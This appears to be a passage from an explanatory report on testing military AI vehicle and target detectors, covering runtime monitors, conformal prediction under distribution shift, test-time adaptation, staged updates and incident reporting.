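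The cases that people do check are also a biased sample. Staff usually follow up only the vehicles that a detector reports, so they find its false alarms but few of its misses. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 of 10,000 vehicles as launchers, and 900 of them are. Analysts then check 300 of the other 9,000 at random and find no launchers. Under the zero-failure bound, up to about 1% of those 9,000, or 90 vehicles, could still be launchers, so the detector could be missing up to 9% of all launchers (90 of 990). Analysts can't estimate the miss rate without checking vehicles that the detector didn't report, which is tedious and takes up sensor time.

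### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor works without the right answer, so it can raise an alarm while the model is in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) puts three monitors in sequence around a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Officials from three of the ten Pentagon projects in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects.

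The first check compares the aircraft's position and angle with the range of approaches that the designers intended. The second looks for unfamiliar images by measuring each image's brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The third runs after the model has processed the image, and compares values from inside the network with those it produced when it found runways correctly in training.

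Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the second check is only a rough guide to error, because a model can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. Writing down the intended conditions was also useful because it showed that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in their dataset fell within the intended range of approaches.

A monitor can also check whether different sensors agree. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes such a check for cars. The software takes a model's prediction of an object's position, size and heading, calculates the radar return such an object should produce, and measures how much the real return differs. A bare plywood decoy might fail this check, though one with a metal frame might pass.

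When sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from the previous few moments and suspecting the sensor whose data differs more from the prediction. Some faults are harder to find this way. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software can freeze or delay the data before fusion, and a misaligned sensor can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor appears to be working.

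When a check fails, the system can abstain, giving no answer and passing the image to a person. A moving vehicle can't always wait for a person, so it needs a simpler fallback. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), several AI models each list the objects around a car, and a voting step excludes any model whose list differs too much from the others. If a second monitor detects an object unlike the training data, the car switches to fixed rules that sort laser measurements by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The system also records the sensor data from every alarm for later tests and training. A launcher detector could similarly fall back to reporting "long vehicle" without naming the type.

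The 2025 guidebook from the Department of Defense calls this arrangement runtime assurance and warns that it complicates testing. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects when the model is undependable, that the system switches to the fallback in time, and that the fallback performs adequately in the cases where it takes over. Those will mostly be hard cases, so a good score in clear weather is weak evidence that the fallback is adequate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that one shared failure can defeat both the monitor and the fallback. For example, ice on the only camera would disable both.

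An alarm also has to lead to action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying what response each alarm requires, by when, and who is responsible for it. Without such rules, commanders in a hurry can set alerts aside, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

### How many errors does a monitor catch?

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 images. Of these, 100 come from shifted conditions, where it errs 30% of the time, and 900 are normal, where it errs 2% of the time. It therefore gets 48 wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the shifted images and 5% of the normal ones and sends them to people:

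| Images | Total | Sent to people | Errors sent to people | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 80 | 24 | 6 |
| Normal | 900 | 45 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 125 | about 25 | about 23 |

The error rate on images that the system still handles alone falls from 4.8% to 2.6%, which leaves about 23 errors in 875 images. Sending people 125 images at random would have left about 42. But people also have to review about 100 images that the detector got right. Dario and colleagues measure the same three effects in their runway work, calling them safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

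These numbers are based on the assumption that, within each group, the monitor is equally likely to flag an image whether the detector is right or wrong about it. If the 20 shifted images that the monitor misses are the most deceptive ones, and the detector errs on 60% of them, about 29 errors remain instead of 23. People may also miss some of the 25 errors sent to them.

Most of the remaining errors are on normal images, so better detection of unfamiliar conditions would not remove them. If half the images became shifted, the monitor would send people 425 images instead of 125, more than tripling their workload when the detector was performing worst.

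### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can set a monitor's threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system gives a set of labels instead of one, and the set should include the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Testers first run the model on labelled images, say 99 of them. They give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right label, so a high score means that the model did badly. Then they sort the scores and take one as the threshold:

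threshold = the k-th smallest of n scores, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the share of sets that may omit the right label. With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every label the model gives a probability of at least 30%. The score of a new image from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the threshold and the set includes the right label.

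A system can use these sets to decide when to abstain. It answers if the set is "launcher" alone and asks a person if the set is "launcher or crane carrier". But the 90% applies to all the sets together. If 60 of 100 sets contain one label, and all ten of the wrong sets are among them, then only 50 of the 60 answers the system gives on its own (83%) are right.

The guarantee also requires the new image to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that the images were equally likely to come in any order. A shift to snow breaks this condition. If the model gives the right label a probability below 30% in a quarter of snowy images, the sets will include that label only 75% of the time, while the system still reports a 90% guarantee.

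Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured the effect on three fairly small models that match an image to the best-fitting label. They set the threshold so that the sets of labels would include the right one 90% of the time on ordinary photographs, then tested the models on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. With one common scoring method, the sets included the right label about 86% of the time overall, but less than 70% of the time for 10% to 12% of the kinds of object, and never for the worst.

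Raising the target did not solve the problem. At a target of 99.9%, one model's worst kind of object reached only 31%, even though the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. None of the measurements taken on the original photographs predicted which kinds of object would fail. Recalibrating with labelled sketches of every kind of object helped substantially, but an army rarely has equivalent labelled data for a new theatre. A commander who cares mainly about launchers should therefore ask for the rate on launchers, measured in that theatre, and give little weight to the average.

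### Testing a model against shifts as they occur

When a monitor detects a shift, operators still need to know how much it harms the model's performance. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, estimate this by reproducing the shift on older data with known answers. They first distinguish between two kinds of cause. If satellite images have become whiter, for example, snow may have fallen, or a software change may have brightened every image. For snow, testers would give more weight to the snowy images in their labelled collection. For the software change, they would brighten the labelled images in the same way and run the model again. Confusing the two causes can make the estimate worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

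The team tested the method on tables of records, not images, and simulated the software faults. Across 12 datasets with added missing values, estimates that assumed accuracy had stayed the same were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Reproducing both causes reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

In Leest and colleagues' worked case, a music service predicts which customers will leave and learns 37 days later whether it was right. The method helped show which faults were worth repairing. One fault, for example, affected many records but did little harm. But the method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled. They did not establish the cause. The method can reproduce only changes that show up in the recorded conditions, so it would probably also miss an opponent's new decoy.

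### Models that adapt during use

Some models use test-time adaptation, adjusting themselves to new conditions as data arrive, usually without labels. One simple method recalculates the averages the network uses to put its internal numbers on a common scale, then combines the network's predictions for each image and its mirror image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* that this method raised accuracy on badly degraded images from 57% to 80%.

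On another dataset, the same method cut accuracy from 51% to 23% when the images arrived grouped by class. If nearly every image in a batch shows a truck, the features of a truck become the new average, and the network can no longer use them to tell trucks from anything else. A drone following a convoy would produce this kind of batch.

Zhang and colleagues propose labelling a few images in each batch to decide whether to use the adapted predictions. With this method, accuracy on the grouped images was 51.3%, so the labels prevented the damage but added almost nothing to the original model's accuracy. They also show that if the labelled images are unrepresentative enough, adding more labels only makes the wrong choice more likely.

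Multimodal models have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested their self-adjusting model, described earlier, on video clips with sound. On one benchmark with corrupted sound, the unadapted model scored 25.6%. An older method called Tent, which adjusts a model to make its predictions more confident, reduced this to 4.5%, while the new method raised it to 37.5%. When some clips had lost their sound or picture, all nine older methods scored below the unadapted model's average of 47.6%, and the new method reached 48.1%.

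Adaptation can also fail slowly. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes models that collapse into predicting only a few classes. Resetting them helps but discards what they have learned. *Tempora* (2026) adds that the extra computation needed for adaptation can make answers late or cause a system to miss images.

The main risk for testers is that their evidence no longer applies once the model adapts, because the model in use is no longer the one they examined. They can test the adjustment procedure by running it on long sequences of images in many different orders, including those a convoy would produce. But this requires much more testing than a fixed model does, and an opponent may be able to choose the order in which the deployed model sees images.

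A monitor doesn't remove this risk if it relies on the same errors as the adaptation. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that forecast series such as electricity use and traffic. The monitor it tested was supposed to have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes, much as images from one drone flight share the same weather. In simulations where nothing had changed, this overlap raised false alarms from 2 or 3 of 60 runs to 58 or 59.

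The adapting model also adjusted to lasting changes so quickly that its errors no longer revealed them, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. When feedback arrived as late as it would in practice, the adapting model forecast worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons. Forecasting is a different task from recognising vehicles, but these results are a good reason to keep a frozen copy running alongside any model that adapts.

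### What an update does to past results

An ordinary update raises the same problem, but it is easier to manage because testers at least know when the model changed. Suppose staff can establish the truth about 300 images a month and the supplier updates the model every month. Even if no version makes a mistake on those images, the checks can only put an upper limit of about 1% on each version's failure rate. Three years of checks without a mistake on a single unchanged version would have lowered that limit to about 0.03%. Results from earlier versions can still support a prior belief about the new one, but only to the extent that the versions are similar.

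Regression tests, which rerun old tests on the new version, limit the damage. Testers should compare the two versions' answers on each image, as well as their totals. If the old version got 950 of 1,000 images right and the new one gets 960, the new version may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 30. If most of the new errors involve launchers in snow, the update is a bad choice for a winter campaign.

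Staged fielding limits how much harm a bad update can do before anyone notices. In the first stage, the new version runs on live data but nobody acts on its output, and testers compare its answers with the current version's. This comparison shows how the new version handles current conditions, but not how staff respond to it. Next, one unit uses it with full human review, and other units follow if the error count stays below a limit set in advance. If an update gets 10% of images wrong, a unit that processes 100 images will see about ten errors. Sending it to 50 such units on the same day would produce about 500. Commands also need to keep the old version ready so they can switch back.

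Developers can turn each failure described in an incident report into a regression test. A useful report records the inputs, the model version, any alarms, what the staff did and what the object turned out to be. Reports should cover errors that reviewers caught as well as those that led to a strike. The number of reports is a poor measure of the failure rate, because some units report more than others and unnoticed errors go unreported.

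Ethics also limits how much can be learned from use. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. For a system that recommends targets, these could be 96 strikes on the wrong people, who never agreed to take part in a test. No commander could justify gathering evidence that way. Errors that reviewers catch, and errors in recommendations that nobody acts on, can provide much of the same information without the deaths. When a strike has already killed the wrong people, those responsible should at least investigate it and give the findings to the people who test the next version.
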